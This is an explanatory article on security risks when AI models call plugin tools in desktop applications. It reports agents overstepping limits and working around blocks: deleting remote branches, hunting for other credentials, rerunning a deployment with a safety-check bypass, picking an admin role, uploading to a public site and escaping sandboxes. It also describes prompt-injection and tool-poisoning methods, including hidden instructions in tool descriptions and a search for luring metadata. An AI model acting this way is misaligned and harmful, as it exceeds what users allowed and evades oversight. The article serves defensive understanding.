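# AI models calling plugins in desktop applications: unintended functions, permissions and sandboxes

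## How a desktop program lets a model call its functions

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or look at a calendar. Many desktop programs now give it those abilities through tool calling: the program sends the model descriptions of some of its own functions along with the user's request, and runs whichever function the model names in its reply. Coding assistants work this way, and so do chat applications such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop and agents such as OpenClaw, which carry out longer jobs on a user's own computer. The program that talks to the model and runs the functions is the host application. Each function on offer is a tool, and a plugin is a package that adds one or more tools. (Usage varies. Microsoft, for one, treats "plugin" and "tool" as synonyms.)

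In an ordinary program, the developer decides in advance which function runs when the user clicks a button. With tool calling, the developer supplies the functions, but the model selects which ones to call, and with what values, while the program is running. The program can therefore do things its developer never meant to allow.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a note-taking program on a laptop has four tools. `search_notes` takes a query and returns the notes that match. `read_calendar` takes a date and returns that day's entries, including invitations from other people. `export_file` takes a note and a file path and writes the note to that path. `run_script` takes the name of a script and runs it. The user types, "Find my notes for Thursday's meeting and save them as a file."

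Long before that request, the developer registered the four functions, often with a single line of code each. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, gives an example in FastMCP, an open-source Python framework. The developer writes a marker above a function that adds two numbers, and the framework uses the function's name as the tool's name, its one-line comment as the tool's description, and its parameters as the input schema, a machine-readable list of what the tool accepts. Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion* says that Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building AI agents, also generates the descriptions automatically. This is convenient, but a comment meant for other programmers can become text that steers a model. One stray marker is also enough to turn an internal function into a tool, as happened with a file-writing function in Semantic Kernel itself.

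The host application sends the user's request to the model together with the name, description and parameters of each advertised tool. The model normally doesn't receive the tools' code, so its only information about `export_file` is a few lines of description.

The model replies with a structured call that names the function `search_notes` and gives the query "Thursday meeting" as its argument. The reply is only text in an agreed format, and no function has run yet, so the host can still refuse the call, alter it or show it to the user for approval. If the call goes ahead, it reaches the dispatcher, the code that finds the named function and runs it. The function then has the same effects as if any other code had called it.

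At this stage, the program can catch some errors with little extra work, such as a name that matches no tool or a number where the schema requires text. But a schema usually describes little more than the form of a value. If it only requires the path in `export_file` to be a string, it allows the path of any file on the laptop.

The host then adds the function's result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. With the notes in its context, the model can call `export_file`, get a confirmation back, and tell the user that the job is done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a model working through a user's task by calling tools in a loop. Nobody fixes the number or order of the calls beforehand. If a tool rejects a date because it is in the wrong format, the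 host normally passes the error to the model, which can try again with a different value.

### Plugins, servers and desktop extensions

Sometimes the developer of the host application writes all the tools, but more often some come from other people, and the application and tools then need a shared protocol. The usual one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) called it the de facto standard and warned that it had spread faster than its security model had developed. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) reported that the main software kits for MCP were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. The revision released that month is still current, and the next is due on March 30, 2027, according to the same blog. Tool calling is older than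 MCP, and Beretta and colleagues note that many of the weaknesses they describe also apply to tools that don't use it.

MCP calls a plugin a "server", though it may be either a remote service or a small program that the host starts on the same computer. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host creates a separate client, a connecting component, for each server. The client sends `tools/list` to get a list of the server's tools and `tools/call` to run one.

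In this architecture, the host is responsible for security. It keeps the full conversation, gives each server only the information it needs, and enforces consent. This prevents one server from directly reading another's traffic, but it does much less to separate servers inside the model's context, which contains the descriptions of all the advertised tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls for unique tool names only within a single server, so two plugins may each offer a tool named `search`, and the host has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.

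The same specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call and that hosts show users the inputs before sending them. The protocol prescribes no particular way of involving the user. One host can therefore show a dialog before every call to a plugin while another runs the same plugin without any, and both can conform to the standard.

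Since the July 2026 revision, MCP no longer has sessions. A server that must remember something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. Because the calls are linked only by a value that the model copies out, the specification's guidance is that a server with logged-in users should check on every call whether the caller may use that identifier.

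Anthropic introduced desktop extensions so that users could install a local server without the developer tools and hand-edited configuration files this used to require. A desktop extension is a zip archive containing a local MCP server, the libraries it depends on, and a `manifest.json` file that describes it. The user downloads the archive, double-clicks it and presses "Install". Claude Desktop includes Node.js, the runtime Anthropic recommends for these servers, and updates the extensions automatically. It stores secrets such as API keys in the operating system's keychain and passes them to the server at launch. The archives' filenames now end in .mcpb instead of .dxt. Anthropic handed the format to the MCP project in November 2025.

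The Model Context Protocol Blog (2025) likens the format to extensions for Chrome and for the code editor VS Code. This is a fair description of the packaging, but the comparison with Chrome is a poor guide to what an installed extension can do, because a browser extension works through interfaces that the browser controls, while a desktop extension runs as a program on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB* recommends the format for plugins that need direct access to the filesystem, control of desktop applications or the use of existing browser sessions. Anthropic now steers developers who want a place in its public directory towards remote servers if their plugins need none of these.

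### What a local program is allowed to do

Those reasons for building a local plugin also make it risky. A desktop program usually runs with the rights of the person who started it, so it can read, delete or send any file that the user can. The user's passwords, keys and logged-in accounts are often on the same machine. Phones are stricter. Christodorescu and colleagues point to Android, where an app's developer selects from a set of permissions that the operating system defines.

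*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that people install on their own machines. Several components handle each request in turn. One assembles the text for the model, one parses the reply, the dispatcher selects the tool, and a permission gate is supposed to stop forbidden calls. All of them run with the agent's full privileges, and no internal boundary would contain a fault in any one of them. A parser mistake that might only cause a crash in another design can therefore expose the user's files. The researchers collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone. This figure shows that the code around the model has many faults of its own, though it comes from one project and doesn't measure how often other agents fail.

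The invented notes program has the same structure. `search_notes` needs to read only one folder, but the process that runs it can read everything the user can. The tool's description does not restrict this access.

Beretta and colleagues write that the main concern with a plugin on a remote server is access to data, whereas a local server runs commands or code on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises hosts to start local servers in a sandbox, which limits the files, network and programs a process can reach, and to warn users that without one these servers run with the host's privileges.

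The rule on installation is firmer: a host that offers one-click setup of local servers must show the exact command it is about to run and get the user's approval. Delimarsky (2025) proposed this in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* because some hosts could run a command hidden in a configuration link without displaying it. VS Code and Cursor, another code editor, already had such dialogs. Delimarsky concedes that users may still approve a malicious command. Requiring approval at installation also does not limit the plugin's rights once it is installed.

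### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Besides the user's instructions, the model reads what the tools return, some of which strangers may have written. Prompt injection is text in such content that steers the model away from what the user asked. The Record describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve the candidate for interview. The screening software follows that instruction instead of treating it as part of the document. In the notes program, an invitation from a stranger could contain a similar instruction.

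The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes prompt injection to the way models work. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's explanation that nothing inside the model marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it by passing commands and data separately. Models have no such separation, so the NCSC thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be stopped as completely.

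Another difficulty is that users often want a model to act on instructions it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarize an entry in a software project's list of issues. The agent discovers that the entry depends on another one and summarizes both, and nobody would object. Tool descriptions are also instructions from outside, and a model that ignored them could not use the tools. The researchers distinguish a useful change of plan from an injection by where the text came from and how far the change goes. A host that gives the model everything as one run of text keeps little record of where each part came from, and judging how far a change goes requires knowing what the user intended.

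An injected sentence can do more than produce a wrong answer because the model may be able to act with authority that the sentence's author lacks. In computer security this is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

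Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Checking for the billing file by name would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write there using only the user's authority.

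A host application that acts on a model's output is open to the same confusion. It holds the user's rights, and it acts on text that may come partly from someone who has none. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* accordingly recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The word "inherently" matters. Tymshare's compiler at least had separate pieces of code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. Inside a model there is no obvious place to do that. (MCP's own security guidance also uses "confused deputy", but for a narrower fault in the way some servers log in to other services.)

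Microsoft concludes that a model is not a security boundary and that developers should treat any parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

### Three meanings of "unintended"

People who report that an agent did something unintended may be describing different faults, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The developer may not have meant the model to call the function at all. For example, the developer of the notes program might have written `run_script` for a menu command and accidentally registered it along with everything else in the same file. Any call the model makes to it is then unintended, even if the argument is sensible. The developer can fix this by removing the tool from the list and making sure the dispatcher no longer accepts its name.

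A tool the developer meant to offer can also cause problems if the model passes it an unexpected value. For example, the developer may expect `export_file` to write to a documents folder, but the model could supply the path of the user's tax records. Nearly the same thing happened at Tymshare. Removing the tool would remove a feature people want, so the program has to check both the path and the file it actually leads to.

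A problem is hardest to detect when every call in a sequence looks fine. Suppose the model reads the calendar, where a stranger's invitation contains a request for some private notes. The model then finds the notes with `search_notes` and exports them to a folder that the user shares with other people. Each call is a normal use of its function, so a check that examines one call at a time would miss the problem. To catch it, the check would need data showing that the request came from the invitation, or that the notes were private and the folder was shared.

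Even without an attacker, a model can misread a request or guess at a path and produce the same call that an injected sentence would have produced. Here, "unintended" means that the developer did not mean to allow something, though the user may be delighted that the program can do it. A developer can at least write down what is allowed, and a program can check it.

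## Functions exposed to the model by mistake

Three sets of functions matter for any one request. *I* holds the functions the developer intends the model to be able to use for that request. *A* holds the advertised tools, the ones whose descriptions go to the model. *D* holds the functions the dispatcher will run if the model names them. A program avoids the failure described here when

*D* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *I*

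In words, the dispatcher runs only what the program advertised, and the program advertises only what the developer intended.

Strictly, *D* ⊆ *I* would be enough, since a function the dispatcher refuses to run can do no harm. But *I* often exists only in the developer's head, so code can't check *D* against it. *A* and *D* both exist in the running program, so a few lines of code can compare them. A person then has to compare *A* with *I* by reading the list and deciding whether each function belongs there.

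Suppose a user asks a notes program to export the notes for Thursday's meeting as a file. The developer meant to give the model three functions, `search_notes`, `read_calendar` and `export_file`, but registered `run_script` by accident, so the model receives four descriptions. If the developer then removes `run_script` only from the list sent to the model, anyone who inspects that list will think the problem is solved. But the dispatcher still looks up names among all the registered functions, so it can still run `run_script`. A stranger's calendar invitation can contain the word `run_script`, and the model may copy it into a call.

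The sets also change with the request. If the user only asks what is on their calendar for Thursday, *I* shrinks to `read_calendar`, and a list that includes `export_file` is too long. A developer can settle for one *I* per feature of the program, but the model will then be offered some tools that a given request doesn't need.

### Advertised but not intended

Microsoft Semantic Kernel's SessionsPythonPlugin lets a model write and run Python code. The code runs in an isolated cloud session with its own filesystem, so a harmful script can't affect the machine where the agent runs. The plugin's helper functions, which run on the agent's machine, transfer files to and from the session. In the .NET version, one of these helpers, `DownloadFileAsync`, had the attribute `[KernelFunction]`, which makes Semantic Kernel offer a function to the model. According to Microsoft, the attribute was there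 by accident.

One of the helper's parameters was the path where the file would be saved on the agent's machine. Once the helper was exposed as a tool, the model supplied that path, and no code checked it. An attacker who could get text into the model's input could therefore have the model create a file inside the session and save it outside, including in a folder whose contents the operating system runs at the next sign-in. The attacker could take over the machine this way without a flaw in the session's isolation, because the tool was already able to write files outside the session.

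The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25592 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its entry, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and classes it as path traversal, a failure to keep a file path inside a permitted directory. In its account, Microsoft treats the exposure of the function as the root cause. Its developers removed the attribute, which by itself broke the attack. For programs that call the helper from their own code, they also added a check that works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted directories. Version 1.71.0 has the fix.

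The two descriptions suggest different repairs. For users who could not upgrade at once, the catalogue entry recommended a filter that inspects the path in each upload or download call. This is a sensible stopgap, but it leaves in *A* a function that doesn't belong there and relies on one check of one argument. The upload helper, in both the .NET and Python versions, had the reverse problem: it accepted any local path, so an injected instruction could copy private keys into the session. (Microsoft also reported CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in a search tool that developers did mean to expose, where the trouble lay in the argument.)

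Application developers could have been exposed without ever having heard of `DownloadFileAsync`. Microsoft's *Function Choice Behaviors* explains that Semantic Kernel by default advertises every function of every registered plugin to the model, so a developer who added the plugin to run code also gave the model this helper. The developer can instead pass a list of functions, and the framework then sends only those. In .NET an empty list turns function calling off, but in Python an empty list of included functions has no effect, and the model still receives every function.

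Semantic Kernel is a general framework, and its mistake could also occur outside desktop software. OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own machine, violated *A* ⊆ *I* in a different way. Its operators can specify *I* in a policy that says which tools an agent may have. OpenClaw applied this policy to its core tools before adding tools from bundled plugins, both MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor), so a tool that the policy denied could remain available. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity because it required both a bundled source of tools and a restrictive policy, and did not give outsiders access. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37328 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reports that version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw by applying the policy again to the bundled tools before merging them with the rest.

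### Runnable but not advertised

Spring AI is a framework for adding AI models to Java applications. Like Semantic Kernel, it is general-purpose, and many of the programs built on such frameworks run on servers. A developer attaches a list of tools to each request, and the model receives descriptions of those tools only. *CVE-2026-59318*, by HeroDevs, a company that sells support for old software, describes how the dispatcher handled the model's tool calls. The dispatcher first looked for the called tool's name in the request's list. If the name wasn't there, it searched all the tools registered in the application and ran the match with whatever arguments the model had supplied, so the model could run tools that the developer hadn't attached to the request.

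A model can name a tool that the application never listed for it because the name is just text. The name may come from a user's message, a retrieved document or the result of an earlier call. An attacker has to know or guess it, but a name like `delete_user` would be easy to guess, and anyone can read the names in an open-source program. The application must also contain a tool that is useful to the attacker. Spring's advisory of August 20, *DefaultToolCallingManager Global Resolver Fallback Allows Unadvertised Tool Dispatch via Prompt Injection* (2026), rates the flaw as medium, and MITRE's record of the same title (2026) scores it at 6.5, with high attack complexity. These ratings seem fair for the average application but are probably too low for one that has both administrative tools and a public chat window.

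HeroDevs dates the flaw to 2025. In the later release candidate for version 2.0, Spring (2026) removed a feature that let a request refer to tools by name, and began requiring developers to register each tool and pass it explicitly. Developers therefore had to choose the contents of *A* deliberately, but version 2.0.0 still shipped with the fallback in the dispatcher, so *D* remained as large as before.

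Spring AI 2.0.1 turned the fallback off by default. According to Spring's *Upgrade Notes*, only the tools attached to a request can now run for it, though one line of configuration restores the old behaviour. *Spring AI 2.0.1 Available Now* (Tzolov, 2026) describes the setting as a choice between failing fast and falling back when a tool name cannot be resolved. A program that reads untrusted text should fail fast. The fixed releases of the older 1.0 and 1.1 lines are available only to customers with enterprise support, so other users of those lines have to move to 2.0.1 to get the fix.

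A plugin can have the same gap. An MCP server called mcp-server-kubernetes lets a model manage Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run packaged software. It had three settings, documented as access controls, meant to limit the model to read-only tools, non-destructive tools or a list chosen by the operator. The server applied these settings when a client asked for the list of tools but not when a client called one, so any client that knew a tool's name could use it. An operator who had turned on read-only mode would see no deletion tools in the model's list and could reasonably conclude that the setting worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, calls the control "effectively cosmetic" and scores the flaw at 8.8. Version 3.6.0 fixed it.

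Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this kind of gap, because a model that is behaving well picks from the tools it has been shown, so the dispatcher never receives an unlisted name. To find it, the developer has to send such a name on purpose.

Some functions outside *A* run by design because another tool calls them. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) uses a formal model to predict how changes to an agent's components affect what it can do, and its tests include an agent program called Pi. In these tests, Pi does not offer the AI model a certain search tool and rejects a direct call to it. However, the AI model can call a query tool, and a setting in Pi permits that tool to call the search tool internally. When the server withdraws the search tool, the internal call fails too.

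The same arrangement would be a security hole if nobody had planned it. Suppose `export_file` runs a script to convert the file. Even if the developer deleted `run_script` from both the advertised list and the dispatcher, the model could still start a script by exporting a note. *D* should therefore include the functions each tool can trigger, as well as the names the dispatcher accepts.

### An audit of one local agent

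The 446 OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues collected give some idea of where flaws occur in a local agent's code. The researchers began with all 602 advisories that the project published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, and tried to recover the source code from before each fix. They kept the advisories for which they could find the fix and had code to scan. They wanted to find out whether automatic scanning could have caught these flaws, all of which OpenClaw's maintainers already knew about.

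Twelve of the 446 flaws were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest class was authorization bypass, with 77, followed by path traversal with 31 and command injection with 30. Authorization bypass means that the program checks permission but gets the check wrong. The flaws in Spring AI and the Kubernetes plugin are in the same class. The class is broad, and many of the 77 flaws probably concern who may call OpenClaw and don't involve an exposed tool.

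The researchers also divided the agent's code by component, according to what untrusted data each part handles and what it can do with it:

| Component | Typical fault |
|---|---|
| Prompt builder and memory writer | Outside text enters the prompt as if it were a trusted instruction |
| Tool dispatcher and skill loader | A value chosen by the model reaches a shell command or a file path unchecked |
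| Permission gate and isolation | A tool reaches files outside its area |
| Network client | The agent fetches an address it shouldn't, or writes secrets to a log |
| Checks on callers | Someone without the right to a function can use it |

For these components, they wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, two programs that search source code for patterns. They based these on the 229 advisories published before April and tested them on the 217 that followed. Semgrep flagged 21.7% of the later flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones, while CodeQL went from 13.8% to 75.1%. The test was lenient, because a warning anywhere in a file that the fix later changed counted as a success. On OpenClaw's current code, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings, and of the 50 that a reviewer checked, six were correct. An auditor with time to check the warnings could use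 these rules, but a developer who had to run them on every build would soon turn them off.

The rules caught at most half of the flaws in which a deny list lacked an entry. A scanner cannot tell an incomplete list from a complete one unless someone specifies what the list should contain. The stray `[KernelFunction]` label in Semantic Kernel is the same sort of mistake, because it looked exactly like the correct labels on other functions.

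### Restoring the inclusions

So somebody has to write *I* down. The obvious method is explicit opt-in, where no function becomes a tool until a developer chooses it. The attribute in Semantic Kernel already required opt-in for each function, but it failed because the framework's developers had in effect opted in for every application that used the plugin. Each application's own developers should make the choice. In the notes program, they could list three function names beside the code that handles the chat. That list would exclude `run_script` and any function that a plugin adds in its next version.

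A deny list is less work at first than an allow list, but it goes out of date without anyone noticing. OpenClaw used a deny list to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. New settings were added to the program but not to the list, so a model under an attacker's influence could change how the agent ran commands or used the network. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* records that version 2026.4.23 replaced the deny list with an allow list, which refuses changes to any setting not on it. Programs also gain new tools over time. A developer who forgets to add a tool to a deny list gets no warning because the tool still works, whereas forgetting to add one to an allow list breaks the feature and someone complains.

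To ensure *D* ⊆ *A*, the host keeps the list it sent with the request, looks up the model's chosen name only in that list, and returns an error if the name isn't there. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a related check as an extension to MCP. The host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server and checks it on every call, whatever the server has advertised. If the list for a mail server contains only a search tool, the host refuses a call to delete all messages before sending anything over the network, and logs the refusal. This would also have protected a user of the Kubernetes plugin when the plugin's own restrictions didn't work. But because the list is per server, it would let a permitted tool run even when the host had left that tool out of the current request, so the host needs the per-request check as well.

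The check must also cover every route to a function. OpenClaw reserved certain tools for the agent's owner and used hooks, pieces of code that run before each tool call. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) describes how other callers could bypass both the owner restriction and the hooks through a loopback connection, which stays within the same machine. Each additional route makes it more likely that one lacks the check, so it is a good idea to send all calls through a single function.

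Both lists will change as the program does, and a developer can make the changes visible. After an earlier flaw, OpenClaw's developers put the permissions for its gateway, the interface through which other programs reach the agent, into one table. According to OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq*, they also added tests to ensure that every exposed core function has an entry there. The notes program could have a test that compares the advertised tools with a saved list and fails when they differ. A similar test would have flagged `DownloadFileAsync` the day the plugin was added, though a reviewer would still have had to recognize that the function didn't belong.

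A test that runs only at startup can miss many of the tools a model can call. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examines one session of a coding agent in which the initial list contained 30% of the tools the agent could eventually use. The rest were left to be loaded later. A single session can't establish what is typical, but a host that loads tools on demand should repeat the test each time the list grows.

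A plugin update may change the code behind a function without changing its name, so comparing lists of names can miss the change. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, study calls that a model makes before an update and the host carries out after it, for instance because the user took a while to approve them. Such a call is still valid, but its effect may be different. They propose reviewing the effects of each version and letting a waiting call proceed only if the new code's effects fit what the call was approved to do. In a test on six waiting calls, this method completed the three whose results stayed private and blocked the three whose results would have become public. A simpler rule, which ties each call to the exact version it was made for, blocked all six. Under that rule, an update will sometimes cancel harmless work.

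## Why a model picks a tool nobody wanted used

Suppose the developer of the notes program keeps `run_script` because some users like the model to run scripts they wrote. A user asks for Thursday's notes as a file. `export_file` returns an error, and the model calls `run_script` with the name of a script that copies the whole notes folder to a shared drive. Nobody wanted this call, even though the developer deliberately offered the model this tool and the dispatcher correctly accepted its name.

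### A choice made from descriptions

A model writes a tool call the way it writes everything else, by predicting text from its context, so the user's request, earlier results and the tools' descriptions together make some tool names likelier than others. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, approximate the outcome with a score. If *A* is the set of advertised tools, the model calls the tool

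*t*\* = arg max *S*(*q*, *o*, *p*, *m*(*t*)), for *t* in *A*

The model calls the tool with the highest score *S*, given the user's request *q*, what the agent has just observed *o*, the system prompt *p* (the host's standing instructions) and the tool's metadata *m*(*t*), meaning its name, description and parameters. The formula only summarizes how the choice depends on the text, and no separate part of the model computes *S*.

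The metadata is the only input to the score that differs from one tool to the next. If two tools have the same names, descriptions and parameters, they will get the same score, even if one only exports a note and the other also mails a copy to a stranger.

In an access check, by contrast, the program looks up whether a certain caller may do a certain thing to a certain object, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone worded the request. Nothing in *S* represents permission. The developer can write "run scripts only when the user asks for one" in the system prompt, and this will usually make `run_script` less likely, but the sentence is only one input, and other text in the context can outweigh it.

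The scores are also relative, so installing a new plugin can change which tool the model picks even if the existing ones are unchanged. The formula omits a real model's option to call no tool and ask the user a question, which would have been the right choice in several of the incidents below.

### Four causes of a dangerous call

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* listed four reasons why its coding agent, Claude Code, might take a dangerous action:

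- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands what the user wants and works towards it, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent is wrong about what its action will affect. It may take a shared resource for a test copy.
- **Prompt injection.** Planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's task.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

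Overeagerness and mistakes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, though it sounds just as much like a mistake. The difference matters to developers trying to prevent similar incidents, because better information about who owns a file would help an agent that has guessed wrong but does little for one that knows the owner and goes ahead anyway.

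As for misaligned models, Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see this cause in practice. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that had left it more uncertain. The estimate concerns catastrophes, not stray tool calls, and the change does not establish that a model had goals of its own. Still, developers should no longer rely on the March remark.

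The host can't identify the cause from the call, because the call may be the same whether the model guessed, overreached or followed a stranger's instruction. Anthropic concludes that the defence in every case is to block the action.

### When there is no attacker

Most of the incidents Anthropic has published involve no attacker. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and copies can exist on both the user's machine and the team's shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have been a colleague's.

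Neither request specified a target, so the model supplied one. A deletion command is a likely continuation of "clean up", and the user's wording didn't make the local branches a more likely target than the remote ones.

Other incidents began with an error. One agent failed to log in to a service partway through a task and started searching configuration files for other credentials. Another ran a deployment command that failed a preliminary safety check, then reran it with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes another case, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site.

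These cases happen because the host passes errors back to the model for another try. The model receives a refusal as text about a failed attempt, just as it would an error about a date's format, but trying again after a refusal means looking for a way around it. A developer can word refusals to tell the model to stop and ask the user, which should help, but the wording only influences the model's next prediction.

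The billing incident in the August article had a different cause. Someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The choice would have worked in a narrow sense, since an administrator can read the bills. A powerful tool or setting often fits a request as well as a more limited one, and its description seldom gives the model a reason to prefer the limited one. The developer can rule out this choice by offering a tool that grants only read-only roles.

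An agent can also do much more damage than the request would suggest. In a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic reviewer stopped this action, the billing role and the public upload. But the log from March also records an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal cluster.

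Anthropic picked these examples from its own staff's use of its own product, for articles that introduce a safety feature. They are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. Rates have to come from staged tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. Anthropic designed most of the scenarios so that only an escape would solve them, so the rates in everyday work are probably lower. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its score a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

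### Steering the model before any call

An attacker who wants the model to make a particular call can manipulate the terms of the score. A stranger can do this through *o*, the text that a tool returns, by sending a calendar invitation. A plugin's developer can do it through *m*(*t*), even before anyone uses the plugin.

Tool descriptions enter the model's context once the host has connected to the plugin, and every word in them can affect every later prediction. In *Jumping the line*, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a tool that supposedly reported on the user's computer. In the tool's description, the firm falsely stated that all commands on the machine needed a certain prefix, gave an invented technical reason and told the model not to mention the prefix. The prefix actually opened the user's home directory to everyone with an account on the machine. The applications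 the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other plugins' tools. Other researchers call this tool poisoning.

An approval prompt on the poisoned tool doesn't help, because the model doesn't have to call that tool. The harmful command goes through a tool the user already trusts, and any prompt the user sees will name that trusted tool. Separating the servers doesn't help either, since the model reads both servers' descriptions and follows an instruction from one when it calls a tool on the other. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which a plugin author who has no right to run commands runs them through a plugin that does.

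*MindGuard* (2025) divides the results into two patterns. The model may call a legitimate tool unrelated to the request, or it may call the right tool with the wrong arguments. In the notes program, a weather plugin's description could cause an unrequested `search_notes` call, or it could change the folder in the expected `export_file` call. A user is less likely to notice the changed folder, because the call they expected still appears.

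*MindGuard* assumes that the attacker's own server has no permission to do anything dangerous, which is fair for a remote server. But a malicious local plugin can usually read the user's files itself, without steering the model. Poisoned descriptions therefore matter most for remote plugins and sandboxed local ones.

### How often models followed poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large measurement. The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,348 test cases. Each case paired a harmless request with one extra tool, whose description contained an instruction to do something harmful with one of the server's own tools. The researchers put all the descriptions in the model's context, gave it the request and examined the resulting call. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful instruction.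 The test measured only the models, without the approval prompts or filters of any particular host.

Across 20 model configurations, an average of 36.5% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 5.1% for one version of Qwen3, an open model, to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in an otherwise correct call succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Models very rarely refused outright; Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the attack was supposed to stay hidden, but users may still be concerned that their model ran an attacker's tool.

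They also conclude that more capable models are often easier to steer because they follow instructions better. Their data support this for reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Turning reasoning on raised the success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, from 14.0% to 41.8% in the smallest. The evidence that larger models are easier to steer is much weaker. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one (27.1% against 41.8%), and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

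The researchers also took attacks from InjecAgent, a test that places malicious text in a tool's results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The attacks' success rate on the smallest Qwen3 model fell to almost zero. The researchers suggest that a tool's result has more influence because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many and has little effect unless it relates to the task. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to the other.

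### Descriptions that only advertise

The tool descriptions in MCPTox contained instructions to the model, which a scanner can at least search for. Mo and colleagues describe an attack that uses no such instructions. The attacker writes metadata that makes a malicious tool sound like the best choice, so that the model picks it over legitimate ones.

The method is a search. A language model writes a batch of candidate tools, and an agent receives a fixed set of requests with each candidate among the normal tools. The share of requests for which the agent picks the candidate is *p*. Each candidate then gets the value

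*V* = *p* + λ(*p* − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the share that the candidate's parent achieved and λ sets how much an improvement counts. The best candidates become the parents of the next batch, until one is chosen often enough or the rounds run out.

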